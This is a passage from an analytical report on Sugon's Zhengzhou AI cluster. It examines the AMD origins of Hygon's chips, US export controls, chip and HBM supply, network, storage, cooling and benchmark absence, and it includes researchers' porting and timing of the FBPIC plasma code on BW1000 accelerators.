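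The cooperation stopped growing in June 2019. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, had just said at a conference in Taiwan that the company would not license newer technology to Chinese firms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. adds AMD partner and other Chinese tech companies to export blacklist* (2019). The Commerce Department then put Hygon, Sugon and both joint ventures on the Entity List, its export blacklist. AMD now needed a licence to transfer anything more, and the joint venture lost GlobalFoundries as its manufacturer. Hygon kept the technology it already had. Sugon (中科曙光) has since told investors that it had "a certain dependence" on foreign technology when it was put on the list.

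It is hard to tell how much of the original AMD design remains in Hygon's current processors. Hygon (海光信息, 2026) still advertises x86 compatibility in a summary of its 2025 annual report. Wccftech reports that the next C86 will have a new internal design that does at least 15% more work per clock tick and runs four threads on each core. This would be a real change from AMD's Zen cores, which run two. The new processor will also support AVX-512, instructions created by Intel for operating on many numbers at once, which the licensed Zen design lacked. Hygon is moving away from AMD's circuits but still follows an American instruction set because its customers' software requires it.

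### The accelerators' descent from AMD's graphics chips

The CPU licence does not explain where the DCU came from, because accelerators do not use x86 and permission to build an x86 processor gives no right to a graphics design. Yet 缪 and 张 (2022) wrote in *国产 CPU 领军，受益于行业信创加速，成长空间广阔*, a brokerage note on Hygon's share offering, that the company developed its products independently on the basis of AMD's early licence, and they listed the DCU among them. They may have known of a wider licence or simply described two product lines in one sentence.

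The most useful technical evidence comes from ORISE, an older Chinese supercomputer with Hygon chips. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of ageing reactor steel run on ORISE. It describes the machine's accelerators, called DCUs, as "HIP-based" and comparable to AMD's MI60 class. HIP is AMD's programming interface for accelerators, modelled on Nvidia's CUDA, and the MI60 dates from 2018.

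Their figures put each ORISE DCU roughly level with AMD's MI60 in peak FP64 performance. ORISE has 7,086 nodes with four DCUs each, or 28,344 in all, and a peak of 200 PFLOPS. Ignoring the CPUs' small contribution, that is about 7.1 TFLOPS per DCU, and AMD rated the MI60 at 7.4. The two also seem to group threads the same way, judging by the newer BW1000, which uses groups of 64, as AMD's accelerators from that period did, while Nvidia uses groups of 32.

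All this would be expected whether Hygon had obtained AMD's graphics design or had set out to build a compatible chip. AMD releases HIP and its compilers as open-source software and has published manuals for its graphics instruction sets, so another company could imitate the behaviour of an AMD accelerator without seeing its circuits. Han and colleagues report a similarity but do not say that the design was licensed. Still, Hygon was already working closely with AMD when it developed its early DCUs, and the similarity is close enough that some derivation from AMD's design seems more likely than not. The text of the licence, or a comparison of the two chips' circuits under a microscope, would be much better evidence.

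Hygon must have done a good deal of the BW1000's design work without AMD, because the chip's FP64 peak is about four times that of an ORISE card, and AMD sold nothing that fast until late 2021, more than two years after the blacklisting. Hygon may not have needed a new architecture, since a chipmaker can also gain speed by fitting more copies of the same compute unit onto a chip with smaller transistors.

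The software has a clearer American origin. Programs for Hygon's accelerators use an interface compatible with AMD's HIP, which lets researchers port code written for AMD cards. The US government would find it hard to cut off access to HIP, because export rules generally do not cover software that anyone can download. AMD could still change HIP in ways that suit only its own chips, and Hygon would then have to maintain its version alone.

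### What the Entity List forbids

Exports to organisations on the Entity List need a US government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security added Sugon and Hygon to the list on 24 June 2019. In its notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), the bureau described Sugon as one of three organisations leading China's effort to build exascale computers and wrote that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military uses and users of its machines. It added Hygon because of its ownership, calling Sugon its majority owner. According to the shareholder list in 缪 and 张's note, Sugon held 32.1% of Hygon in 2022, making it the largest shareholder but not a majority owner. Either Sugon's stake had shrunk or the bureau had used the term loosely.

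The notice lists today's Hygon as "Higon", with THATIC as an alias, and gives "Hygon" as an alias of another company, Haiguang Integrated Circuit. The notice covers both companies and Haiguang Microelectronics, so the confusing spelling exempts none of them.

For each of them, the Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence for every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, with a "presumption of denial" and no exceptions. The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that this binds suppliers anywhere in the world. The regulations still apply to American goods after they leave the US, so a dealer in Singapore needs a licence to resell a US chip to Sugon. They also cover some foreign goods that contain enough American content or are made using certain American technology. A committee of government departments can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote but must be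 unanimous to remove one.

A listing restricts what others may supply, but it does not bar Hygon from using designs it already holds, making chips from them or selling those chips in China. The narrow meaning of "no US chips" is thus roughly what the law has required of Sugon's suppliers since 2019, which makes the headline more believable and less surprising. The law does not prove the headline true, however, because US chips can still arrive through smugglers, old stock or the occasional licence. The Broadcom parts in Sugon's storage arrays must have come by a route like these.

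The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) added seven Chinese organisations, including the older supercomputing centre in Zhengzhou, for acquiring American items for activities that support the military, its modernisation "and/or" weapons of mass destruction. The bureau did not specify which of these applied to Zhengzhou. The terms are the same as in 2019. The centre's entry lists three addresses, two of them on premises of Zhengzhou University, so it clearly refers to the older centre and not to the core node that opened in 2026. That distinction does not allow a supplier to sell to the new site through Sugon, because Sugon is also on the list.

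### Later rules on supercomputers, foundries and memory

The 2019 listing left a large gap for chips made in foreign factories. A chip that Hygon designed in China and had made in Taiwan usually fell outside the rules if it contained little American content. In October 2022 the Commerce Department closed most of this gap for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including Sugon, Hygon and the older Zhengzhou centre. It extended their licence requirement to foreign-made chips from factories that use American equipment or software. Every advanced chip factory outside China does, including those of TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea.

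Another October 2022 rule requires a licence for any item subject to the regulations that is meant for a supercomputer in China, whoever owns it. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 PFLOPS in FP64, or 200 in FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet. At 30 TFLOPS a card, one of Sugon's 640-card cabinets has a peak of 19.2 PFLOPS, so six cabinets would be enough. The Zhengzhou cluster almost certainly qualifies, so the uncertainty about its legal owner matters less for export law.

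In December 2024 the department restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to all of China. The rule applies to stacks that deliver more than two gigabytes a second per square millimetre, and it covers Korean factories in the same way as the 2022 rule. The Decoder describes the restrictions as applying "beyond HBM2E", the type in the BW1000, but that seems imprecise because an HBM2E stack delivers about 450 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, about twice the limit.

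In January 2025, the department issued a further rule on foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, after chips that TSMC had made for a Chinese customer turned up in Huawei accelerators. Under the rule, a foundry must presume that any chip made at the 16-nanometre generation or below is a restricted AI chip, unless an approved designer vouches for it or an approved packaging firm confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Hygon already could not lawfully order such chips from TSMC, but the rule makes it harder for someone else to order them on its behalf.

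### Who manufactures the chips

Hygon has no factory of its own, and neither Sugon's announcements nor Fan and colleagues identify the BW1000's manufacturer or transistor size. The published clues concern other Hygon chips. *Intelligence Portal* (2026), an anonymous online tracker, lists an older DCU, the Z100, as a product of the 12- and 7-nanometre generations, made by the Chinese foundry SMIC and formerly by TSMC. This is plausible but weak evidence about how the BW1000 is made.

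Guru3D's *Hygon C86-7490 CPU Unveiled* is even less reliable on this point. It describes a 64-core processor from a Chinese auction site with "Designed in Chengdu" and "Made in China" on its lid, but attributes the silicon to GlobalFoundries in the United States. GlobalFoundries did make the Dhyana there, but the blacklisting ended that arrangement before this processor appeared, so the writer probably repeated the statement from older coverage. The "Made in China" marking does not establish where the silicon was made either, since it may refer only to where the chip was packaged.

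SMIC is the most likely manufacturer of the BW1000, mainly because export law bars Hygon from using TSMC or Samsung, and SMIC is the main Chinese foundry with a 7-nanometre process. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon, a rival Chinese accelerator company, depends on that process. It uses an older kind of lithography that has to expose some layers several times to make such small features, which raises costs.

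SMIC would have had enough capacity to make the chips for the July cluster's 100,000 cards. If each BW1000 uses one very large chip of 800 square millimetres, about 65 fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. If only 30% of those worked, the cluster would need roughly 5,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025. The cluster would have taken about 11% of one month's output, or 22% if each card has two such chips. Hygon has not published the chip's size or yield, but SMIC could still fill the order under much worse assumptions. Hygon has to compete for that capacity with Huawei and Cambricon, whose needs are much larger.

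Hygon could also have stockpiled silicon from TSMC before October 2022, or obtained it later through another company, as Huawei did. Old stock could account for some of the 100,000 cards, but probably not all of them, because the model's software dates from about 2025.

If SMIC did make the chips, the cluster still depends on American technology, because SMIC built its advanced production lines with equipment from the US companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Hygon may also rely on American software to design its chips, since two US companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and the US-based design software business of Germany's Siemens dominate that market. These suppliers need a licence to supply Hygon, but any software it already has can keep working. The announcements do not name the design software that Hygon used.

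### Where the memory comes from

A stack of HBM2e usually holds up to 16 GB, so the BW1000 probably uses four stacks to reach its 64 GB. The combined bandwidth of four stacks would also match the card's 1.8 terabytes a second. At four stacks per card, July's 100,000 cards would contain 400,000 stacks.

Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix and the American company Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM. Chinese buyers stocked up before the restrictions. The Decoder, citing SemiAnalysis, puts their stockpile at 13 million stacks, of which 11.4 million came from Samsung. Samsung reportedly shipped 7 million of these in the month after the restrictions were announced and before they took effect. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, and expected CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory chips, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026.

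The Zhengzhou cluster would need about 3% of that stockpile, or a fifth of CXMT's expected output for 2026. The stockpile is the more likely source, because many of the cards must have been in production before CXMT could supply much. But these estimates are about Huawei's needs, and SemiAnalysis does not trace any stacks to Hygon. The October 2022 rule probably made direct purchases from Samsung unlawful for Hygon two years before the general restriction, so any Korean stacks would have come from earlier stock or through an intermediary.

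中财网's *海光信息全栈AI算力爆发 DCU适配头部大模型* (2026), a summary of brokers' research from September, gives a more direct hint. The brokers expected a switch to domestic HBM to benefit Hygon's profits in the long run. Hygon would have little left to gain if it had already completed the switch, which suggests that at least some of its HBM was still foreign in 2026, though the brokers may not know where the company buys it.

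### Two readings of "no US chips"

The table applies both meanings of the phrase to each layer of the cluster.

| Layer | Chips or tools bought from US companies? | Dependent on US technology? |
|---|---|---|
| CPU design | no, Hygon's | yes, through AMD's licence and x86 |
| Accelerator design | no, Hygon's | probably in origin |
| Accelerator software | no purchase needed | yes, through compatibility with HIP |
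| Fabrication | very unlikely | almost certainly, through equipment |
| HBM | probably not | almost certainly, wherever it was made |
| Chip design tools | undisclosed | undisclosed, but likely |
| Network chips | no, by Sugon's and Hygon's accounts | undisclosed |
| Storage, ordinary memory and small components | undisclosed | undisclosed |

The narrow reading of "no US chips" is very probably right for the chips that do the computing, because outside users identified the accelerator as Hygon's and US law has made American replacements difficult to buy. For the network, the only evidence is the companies' own statements. Nobody has published a parts list for the rest of the machine, so "no US chips anywhere in the building" remains unproven, and the Broadcom example is a reason to doubt it.

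The CPUs alone make the broad reading false. But some of this dependence gives the United States little power over the cluster today, because Washington cannot take back the Zen design or stop Hygon from using x86 and HIP. It has more influence over what Hygon and its manufacturers have to keep buying, such as spare parts for chipmaking equipment, new design software and HBM. Sugon has announced a second system of 100,000 cards. If that system uses the BW1000, it will need another 400,000 stacks of HBM, and the Korean stockpile should have run out by then.

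## Network, storage and cooling: the builder's figures and public benchmarks

The peak speeds calculated earlier assume that no card ever waits for another. How close a real job comes to those speeds depends on the network, storage and cooling, and nearly all the figures for these come from Sugon. The figures are believable, but they do not establish that all 100,000 cards can work on one job. Li Bin told Yang that no large AI model could yet run on that many. Sugon's storage system leads a public ranking, although the published accounts do not place the tested system in Zhengzhou. The cluster is not on TOP500, the main list of the world's fastest supercomputers.

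### One step of a job on 10,240 cards

Each 640-card cabinet in a 10,240-card scaleX unit is a supernode, a large group of accelerators with direct links between them. In older designs, only cards in the same server are linked directly, so data for another server has to go through ordinary processors and the network, which adds delay. A Lenovo manager told China Daily that Lenovo's supernodes are over 30% more efficient than traditional servers. That is a seller's figure for a different product, but the reason for the gain should also apply to Sugon's cabinets.

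When a scaleX unit trains a neural network small enough to fit on one card, every card holds a full copy of the network and processes different examples. Each card calculates how the network's weights should change to reduce the errors. The cards then exchange these corrections and add them up, so that every copy gets the same update. No card can start the next step until the total is complete, so one slow card delays the other 10,239. With a larger network, each card holds only a part, and the cards also have to exchange intermediate results during each step.

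A simulation follows much the same cycle. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks, one for each card. In every time step, each card calculates the new wind, temperature and pressure in its block, then sends the values at the block's edges to the cards holding the neighbouring blocks. This exchange usually involves far less data than training does, but the steps can be very short, so even small delays add up.

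Both kinds of job periodically save their state to storage as a checkpoint. After a fault, a job restarts from its last checkpoint and repeats only the work done since.

### The scaleFabric network

Sugon's own network, scaleFabric, connects the cabinets and carries 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second through each port. A BW1000 accelerator reads its own memory 36 times as fast, so a well-written program sends as little data over the network as it can.

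On an ordinary network, the sender's processor copies data into the operating system's buffers and divides it into packets, and the receiver's processor unpacks it and copies it again. With remote direct memory access (RDMA), the network adapters do this work instead. Once two programs have set up an area of memory for the transfer, one machine's adapter can read or write the other machine's memory directly, leaving both processors free for other work.

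RDMA works best on a lossless network. An Ethernet switch normally discards packets when its buffers fill up, and the sender has to resend them. Engineers can reduce the losses by letting a congested switch signal its neighbours to pause, but the pauses can spread back through the network and even halt it. InfiniBand, the network technology that Nvidia sells for large clusters, prevents these losses by letting a port transmit only after the next port has reported free buffer space.

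陈 calls scaleFabric "IB-like", while Lockwood (2026), in *ScaleFabric*, calls it an implementation of 400-gigabit InfiniBand. The difference matters because a full implementation should work with Nvidia's adapters and switches as well as with existing software. Neither source reports a test of scaleFabric with Nvidia's equipment.

According to 杨, one scaleFabric subnet can support more than 110,000 cards. In InfiniBand, a subnet is the part of a network where one central program sets the routes. Standard InfiniBand identifies each port by a 16-bit address and has only 49,151 addresses for individual ports. Sugon must therefore have extended the addresses, or else several cards share each adapter.

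Sugon's switches have 80 ports each, which is enough to support the claim. In the usual three-level layout, the switches at the two lower levels use half their ports for connections downward and half for connections upward, and switches with *k* ports can join *k*³/4 machines or cards. That gives 128,000 for Sugon's switches and 65,536 for the 64-port switch in an NVIDIA (2021) presentation. Sugon's limit is not a record, because the same presentation advertises more than a million connections with a different layout.

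杨 also gives an end-to-end latency of 0.9 microseconds, the time a very short message takes to arrive. Sugon probably measured this between machines close together, because light takes about half a microsecond to travel through 100 metres of fibre and a message between distant cabinets passes through up to five switches. Bandwidth matters more than latency for messages longer than 45,000 bytes, the amount a port can send in 0.9 microseconds.

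杨's article rates scaleFabric as equal to the best in the industry. scaleFabric matches the port speed Nvidia announced in 2021, but Nvidia now also sells a faster generation, Quantum-X800. China Daily calls scaleFabric China's first domestically developed RDMA network. Digitimes' *Chinese server maker Sugon unveils 400G AI fabric to rival Nvidia InfiniBand* makes a narrower claim that is easier to believe, that scaleFabric is Sugon's first fully self-developed RDMA network at 400G.

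### Communication and failures at 100,000 cards

A worked example shows why ten times as many cards do not make a job ten times as fast. Suppose one training step needs 2 seconds of computing on 10,240 cards, and each card has 4 gigabytes of corrections to combine with the others. In a common method, the cards form a ring and pass pieces of the total around it. The time this takes is roughly

communication time = 2 × data ÷ bandwidth + 2 × number of cards × latency

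The table assumes that every card has its own 50-gigabyte port and that the 0.9-microsecond latency applies throughout. The total amount of computing stays the same.

| Cards | Computing | Moving the data | Latency | Whole step | Share spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 32 s | 0.16 s | 0.001 s | 32.16 s | 99.5% |
| 10,240 | 2 s | 0.16 s | 0.018 s | 2.18 s | 92% |
| 102,400 | 0.2 s | 0.16 s | 0.184 s | 0.54 s | 37% |

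With ten times as many cards, the step is only four times as fast. Good software can improve this by adding up the corrections within each cabinet first, which removes almost all of the latency and makes the largest system six times as fast as one unit. It can also send some results while the cards are still computing. Giving each card more examples per step also helps, but beyond a certain point the extra examples barely improve the update.

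Delays from waiting for the slowest card also become more frequent as the cluster grows. If each card has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stalling during a step, stalls delay 6% of steps on 640 cards, 64% on 10,240 and practically all of them on 102,400.

Li Bin probably had engineering problems like these in mind when he told 杨 that Sugon needs to work on the algorithms with the companies that develop the models. He said these companies had completed full training runs at the 10,000-card level. 陈 reports that more than 70 applications had also reached this level. Jobs of this size fit within a single scaleX unit, which is about a tenth of the cluster.

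Larger jobs also fail more often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one per 50,000 card-hours. The announcements from Zhengzhou give no failure rate, but at Meta's rate, a job would run for about five hours between failures on 10,240 cards and about half an hour on 100,000.

Frequent failures call for frequent checkpoints, which also take time. A standard rule gives the best interval between them:

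interval = √(2 × time to save × time between failures)

If saving takes one minute, the job on 10,240 cards should save every 24 minutes and would lose about 8% of its time to saving and repeated work. On 100,000 cards, it should save every 8 minutes and would lose about 26%. Restarting after each failure would add to these losses.

### ParaStor and the IO500 ranking

Fast checkpointing requires fast storage. Sugon's storage system, ParaStor, spreads each file over many servers, which can all read or write parts of it at once. The IO500 ranking scores such systems on a combination of bandwidth, the rate at which data moves, and metadata speed, the rate at which the system can create, find and delete files.

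In June 2026 the flash version, ParaStor F9000, took first place in both the ranking's production list and its 10-node production list, according to Sugon (2026). The 10-node list limits how many machines may send requests to the storage, which makes systems of different sizes easier to compare. Production systems must be in real use and store either redundant copies or check data in case parts fail. ParaStor was not the fastest system overall in that round. Huawei (2026) reports that its own storage at Peng Cheng Cloud Brain III topped the separate research list with 2.8 times the previous record score.

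*ISC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) gives the most detailed outside account of ParaStor's entry. The tested system had 442 servers and 5,304 flash drives. It used fewer servers and about half as many drives as the previous leader, a system at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, but had over twice the bandwidth and metadata speed. ParaStor used the standard file interface that ordinary programs use, whereas Argonne's entry used a special one.

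Each ParaStor server read 80 gigabytes a second and wrote 73 in the easier bandwidth tests. At those rates, 442 servers would read about 35 terabytes a second and write about 32. If Zhengzhou has a system like this, it could save 1.9 petabytes in one minute, about 30% of all the memory on 100,000 cards, so a minute is a reasonable allowance for saving the state of a very large simulation. A training checkpoint for an AI model with a trillion weights is perhaps 16 terabytes and would take half a second.

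Lockwood has doubts about the system's reliability. ParaStor divides data into fourteen pieces and adds two check pieces, so it can rebuild the data after losing any two pieces. But each server has only twelve drives, so the sixteen pieces must be spread over several servers, which adds delay. The usable capacity also leaves almost no room for metadata. Lockwood suspects that Sugon sacrificed some safety for metadata speed, and points out that storage is easiest to run fast when it is empty. He works for VAST Data, which also sells storage, so he has a commercial reason to be critical. But he was impressed overall, and called the design modern and suited to production use.

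Neither Sugon's statement nor Lockwood's account names the site of the tested installation. Zhengzhou is the obvious candidate, because each server in the entry had four 400-gigabit scaleFabric adapters and Zhengzhou is the largest announced site with that network. 陈 also mentions the two first places while describing the cluster. But Sugon has built many other large clusters, so the result is better evidence about the product than about the Zhengzhou cluster.

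### Boiling coolant and electricity use

The cluster's boards sit in a transparent liquid that boils on contact with the hot chips, absorbing a lot of heat. In systems of this kind, the vapour rises to pipes of cooler water, condenses on them and drips back into the tank, while the water carries the heat out of the building. When a chip produces more heat, more liquid boils, but the liquid's temperature hardly changes. Li Bin told Yang that these steady conditions also make the components more reliable.

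According to 陈, the coolant is Chinese and the site uses natural cooling all year. Natural cooling normally means outdoor air cools the water without refrigeration. Summer temperatures in Zhengzhou can reach 40°C, so the coolant has to boil well above that. Coolants that boil at about 50°C are common, so year-round natural cooling is plausible.

杨 reports a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.04. PUE is a site's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses, so for every 100 watts of computing, Zhengzhou would use four watts for everything else. Immersion cooling makes a very low PUE possible, but transformers and backup power supplies alone often lose several percent. Sugon may have counted only the cooling, or measured in favourable conditions. Neither 陈 nor 杨 gives the period of measurement, and a full year's meter readings would be far more informative than this one figure.

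PUE also understates one advantage of immersion, which is that immersed servers need no fans. The fans inside an air-cooled server count as computing equipment, so the power they use does not raise PUE.

The BW1000's power draw is unpublished, so the table estimates total power use from three assumed values for the card. It adds 30% for ordinary processors, network and storage, which is a rough assumption. The two site columns, but not the cabinet column, also include the claimed PUE.

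| Assumed power per card | One 640-card cabinet | Site with 60,000 cards | Site with 100,000 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 watts | 0.33 MW | 32 MW | 54 MW |
| 600 watts | 0.50 MW | 49 MW | 81 MW |
| 800 watts | 0.67 MW | 65 MW | 108 MW |

The middle row is the best guess because it uses 600 watts, the figure listed for an earlier Hygon card, though that listing is unreliable. It would put the July cluster at about 80 megawatts, nearly twice the 42 megawatts that Tom's Hardware gives for LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top of TOP500. All three estimates fit within the cabinets' advertised cooling capacity of about a megawatt. Sugon chose immersion cooling because air cannot practically remove half a megawatt of heat from one cabinet.

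### The cluster's absence from TOP500 and other benchmarks

Four public benchmarks could test parts of the builder's account.

| Benchmark | What it measures | What it would test in Zhengzhou | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP500 | FP64 speed in HPL, a program that solves one huge set of linear equations | whether most of the cards can work on one job | none by November 2026 |
| HPL-MxP | speed on a similar problem, mostly in short formats, with a final answer of FP64 accuracy | the mixed precision that Sugon promotes | not in the top four in June 2026 |
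| Green500 | HPL speed per watt | power draw and efficiency | none, since it ranks only TOP500 machines |
| MLPerf | time to train or run standard neural networks | AI speed, including the quality of the software | none mentioned in the announcements |

Indirect but strong evidence suggests that the cluster is not on the TOP500 list. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) reports that a China Telecom system with Hygon processors joined the list in November, the first new entry with Hygon chips since 2018. 东方财富网's *TOP500新增28套超算* adds that this was China's only new system that month. The Zhengzhou cluster would also be easy to notice on the list. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) puts the tenth-placed machine in June at 434.9 PFLOPS, less than 15% of Zhengzhou's theoretical maximum in July.

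TOP500 lists LineShine fourth in HPL-MxP in June, with 7.92 EFLOPS. The Zhengzhou cards' estimated BF16 peak is three to six times that, so a good run could have placed the cluster near the top. Its prospects in Green500 are worse. At 600 watts a card, even its FP64 peak would be about 38 billion operations a second per watt, while Tom's Hardware reports measured results of 52 billion for LineShine and 61 billion for the American machine El Capitan.

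Chinese centres have had good reason not to submit results to these lists, so the cluster's absence does not mean that it is slow. 东方财富网 counts 173 Chinese systems on TOP500 in November 2021, against 18 now. Lockwood reports that at a conference in June 2026, James Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University showed Chinese entries on TOP500 next to Chinese institutions on the US Entity List. Sugon has been on the Entity List since 2019 and has little more to lose, but the node's operator might have more to lose. State support may be another obstacle, since Zhengzhou's core node is a national project. Lockwood quotes a New York Times report that LineShine's designers felt free to submit results because they had built it without government funding.

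The test is also hard to complete on a machine of this size. An HPL run that filled 80% of the July cluster's memory would take nearly an hour and a half at 70% of peak speed, and one failed card can ruin it. If failures came every half hour on average, only about one attempt in seventeen would finish. Engineers can shorten the run by solving a smaller problem, but this usually lowers the speed achieved. A successful result would be much better evidence that most of the cards exist and can work together than an announcement would be.

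China's TOP100 list may include the cluster under another description. *2026中国高性能计算机TOP100榜单发布* (赵, 2026) reports that second and third place in November 2026 went to two machines, of 1.322 and 1.195 EFLOPS, that an unnamed server supplier had installed at computing centres. The list must count both as "computing services", because supercomputing centres have 38.49% of its total performance and LineShine accounts for 36%, which leaves too little for either machine. The core node also sells computing services.

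The faster machine's result would be 44% of the peak of 100,000 BW1000s or 73% of the peak of 60,000. The second figure is normal for this test, which makes Zhengzhou a plausible match. But Zhao names neither the sites nor the chips, and another supplier could have built both machines for internet companies, possibly with foreign accelerators.

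## Measurements by researchers who ran programs on the cluster

The most detailed public timings from the Zhengzhou cluster come from a plasma simulation that Fan and colleagues ran there in 2026. One BW1000 accelerator was 1.04 to 1.46 times as fast as an Nvidia V100, a 2017 card, but eight BW1000s were slower than one. Other programs have scaled far better, including a weather model that ran on 24,576 of the cluster's cards, but the only public data on those runs are a few headline figures in the press. Most of Fan's team work at Zhengzhou's older supercomputing centre, but they published the poor eight-card result, which a sales document would probably have left out.

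### Moving a program from CUDA to HIP

Code written for Nvidia's CUDA does not run directly on a Hygon card, but converting it can be easy because HIP uses nearly the same functions under slightly different names. *Extending the reach of real-space real-time TDDFT* (2026) reports that the developers of Octopus, which simulates electrons in molecules and solids, did much of the work with macros, short definitions that swap one function name for another when the program is compiled. AMD's hipify tool translates CUDA source code automatically, but it cannot translate calls to Nvidia library functions that have no HIP equivalent, a problem raised in *Mixed-Precision Performance Portability of FFT-Based GPU-Accelerated Algorithms for Block-Triangular Toeplitz Matrices* (2025).

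Hygon's users were converting CUDA programs before the Zhengzhou cluster existed. *Extending DD-αAMG on heterogeneous machines* (2024) describes translating a particle-physics program for ORISE, the older supercomputer with Hygon accelerators. Hygon supplies the compiler and libraries for this work in its DCU Toolkit (DTK).

The plasma code, FBPIC, was harder to move because its accelerator routines were written in Python rather than CUDA's own language. A tool called Numba translated them into Nvidia's low-level instructions each time the program ran. Numba once had a similar translator for AMD's software, but its developers stopped maintaining it. An earlier attempt to run FBPIC on an AMD MI250X accelerator used a version of Numba that presents HIP as if it were CUDA, but some functions didn't work and the program ran more slowly than expected.

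Fan and colleagues therefore rewrote the most demanding routines in C and C++, using only features that CUDA and HIP share. The Python library CuPy compiles these routines for whichever card is present. Because HIP is similar to CUDA, the team could mostly maintain one set of routines for both makes of card. They did not change the physics, the user interface or how work is divided between cards, so physicists can keep their existing input files with little or no change.

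A program written from the start for several makes of accelerator avoids most of this work. *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (2026) describes a particle-physics code built on Kokkos, a C++ library that lets the same code run on different processors. Its developers ran it on three kinds of CPU, two Nvidia GPUs and a BW1000, using HIP for the BW1000.

### How the plasma team checked its results

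FBPIC simulates particle accelerators in which an intense laser pulse travels through a plasma, a gas of free electrons and ions. The pulse pushes electrons aside and leaves behind a wave whose electric field can accelerate other particles. In each time step, the program looks up the field at every particle's position and moves the particles. It then adds their charge and current to a grid and calculates the new field.

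To check the rewritten program's accuracy, the team first simulated a weak laser pulse, for which physicists can calculate the wave exactly. After 1,500 steps, the largest error in the field along the laser's path was 7.408% for the original program on the V100 and 7.410% for the rewritten one on the BW1000, both within the allowed 8%. Most of that error comes from the simulation method, since all versions have nearly the same error. The two programs' fields differed by about 8 parts in a million.

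The second test used a much stronger pulse, a case with no simple exact solution. The BW1000's result for the laser's field differed from the original program's by 0.049%. The rewritten code differed by 0.052% on the V100, so the discrepancy probably comes from the rewriting and not from Hygon's arithmetic.

### One BW1000 against one V100

The team then timed a laser simulation at three grid sizes, each written as the number of grid points along the laser's path followed by the number outward from it.

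| Grid | Original code, V100 | Rewritten code, V100 | Rewritten code, BW1000 | BW1000's gain with the same code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,452 × 512 | 216 ms | 164 ms | 112 ms | 1.46 times |
| 1,226 × 512 | 157 ms | 109 ms | 90 ms | 1.21 times |
| 1,226 × 256 | 80 ms | 52 ms | 50 ms | 1.04 times |

The last column gives the fair comparison. Comparing the BW1000 with the original code would show speedups of 1.6 to 1.9 times, but some of that comes from the rewriting, which also made the V100 faster.

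The BW1000 has 4.3 times the V100's peak FP64 speed, so even the best of these gains is only a third of what would be expected from peak speed. Memory is the most likely reason, since the BW1000 has only twice the V100's bandwidth. FBPIC probably spends much of its time waiting for data, because particles stored next to each other in the card's memory may be far apart in the plasma, so the card has to fetch field values from scattered places. When several particles add charge to the same grid point, their threads also have to run one at a time.

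The 4.3-fold figure may overstate the BW1000's advantage over the V100 for this program. The Kokkos paper lists the BW1000 with 80 compute units, so each would need to do 375 billion FP64 operations a second to reach the card's 30 TFLOPS. A compute unit in AMD's MI250X does 128 per clock cycle in its ordinary circuits and 256 in its matrix circuits. If Hygon's units are similar, 30 TFLOPS would require an implausibly high clock speed of 2.9 GHz in the ordinary circuits, or a normal 1.5 GHz in the matrix circuits. The peak figure is therefore probably for matrix arithmetic. The particle routines use the ordinary circuits, where the BW1000 would be only about twice as fast as the V100.

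The comparison also depends on problem size. Halving the length of the grid cut the V100's time by a third but the BW1000's by only a fifth, so fixed overhead seems to make up more of the BW1000's step. Each routine takes some time to start regardless of how much work it does, and a small grid may not supply enough threads to keep all the compute units busy. On wider grids, a matrix multiplication in the field calculation also makes up more of the work, and it could benefit from the BW1000's FP64 peak.

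The result also depended heavily on tuning. Accelerator programs divide their threads into blocks, and the best block size differs from card to card. Fan and colleagues tried a range of sizes on the BW1000 for eleven important routines. The worst size took 1.01 to 3.49 times as long as the best, depending on the routine. Choosing the best size for each routine cut the time per step from 149 to 113 ms. That test was probably on the largest of the three grids, since the final times match. If so, the BW1000 would have beaten the V100 by only 10% without tuning. Sorting the particles by a method that moves less data made no real difference, because the extra bookkeeping used up the time saved.

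Fan and colleagues caution that these times compare two whole platforms, including their software, rather than the designs of the chips. The V100 is also easy to outperform by now. Nvidia's H100 has almost twice the BW1000's memory bandwidth and would very probably run FBPIC faster, although the team did not test one.

### From one card to eight

The team also tested the simulation divided among several cards. The strong-scaling test kept the total problem size fixed, so each card had less to do as the number of cards grew. The weak-scaling test kept each card's share fixed, so the total grew with the number of cards. Both tests used settings that let the program split its grid, so their times are not comparable with those in the previous table.

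| Cards | Servers | Fixed problem, time per step | Fixed problem, perfect split | Growing problem, time per step | Growing problem, efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 177 ms | 177 ms | 45 ms | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 122 ms | 89 ms | 60 ms | 74% |
| 4 | 1 | 94 ms | 44 ms | 65 ms | 68% |
| 8 | 2 | 188 ms | 22 ms | 125 ms | 35.5% |

A small fixed problem scales badly on any machine. FBPIC cuts the plasma into slices along the laser's path. With eight cards, each slice is an eighth as long, but the amount of edge data that neighbouring cards exchange stays the same. The cards soon spend more time exchanging data and waiting than calculating. *Performance-portable GPU acceleration of the hybrid particle-in-cell code dHybridR* (2026) reports the same pattern for another plasma code on three American supercomputers.

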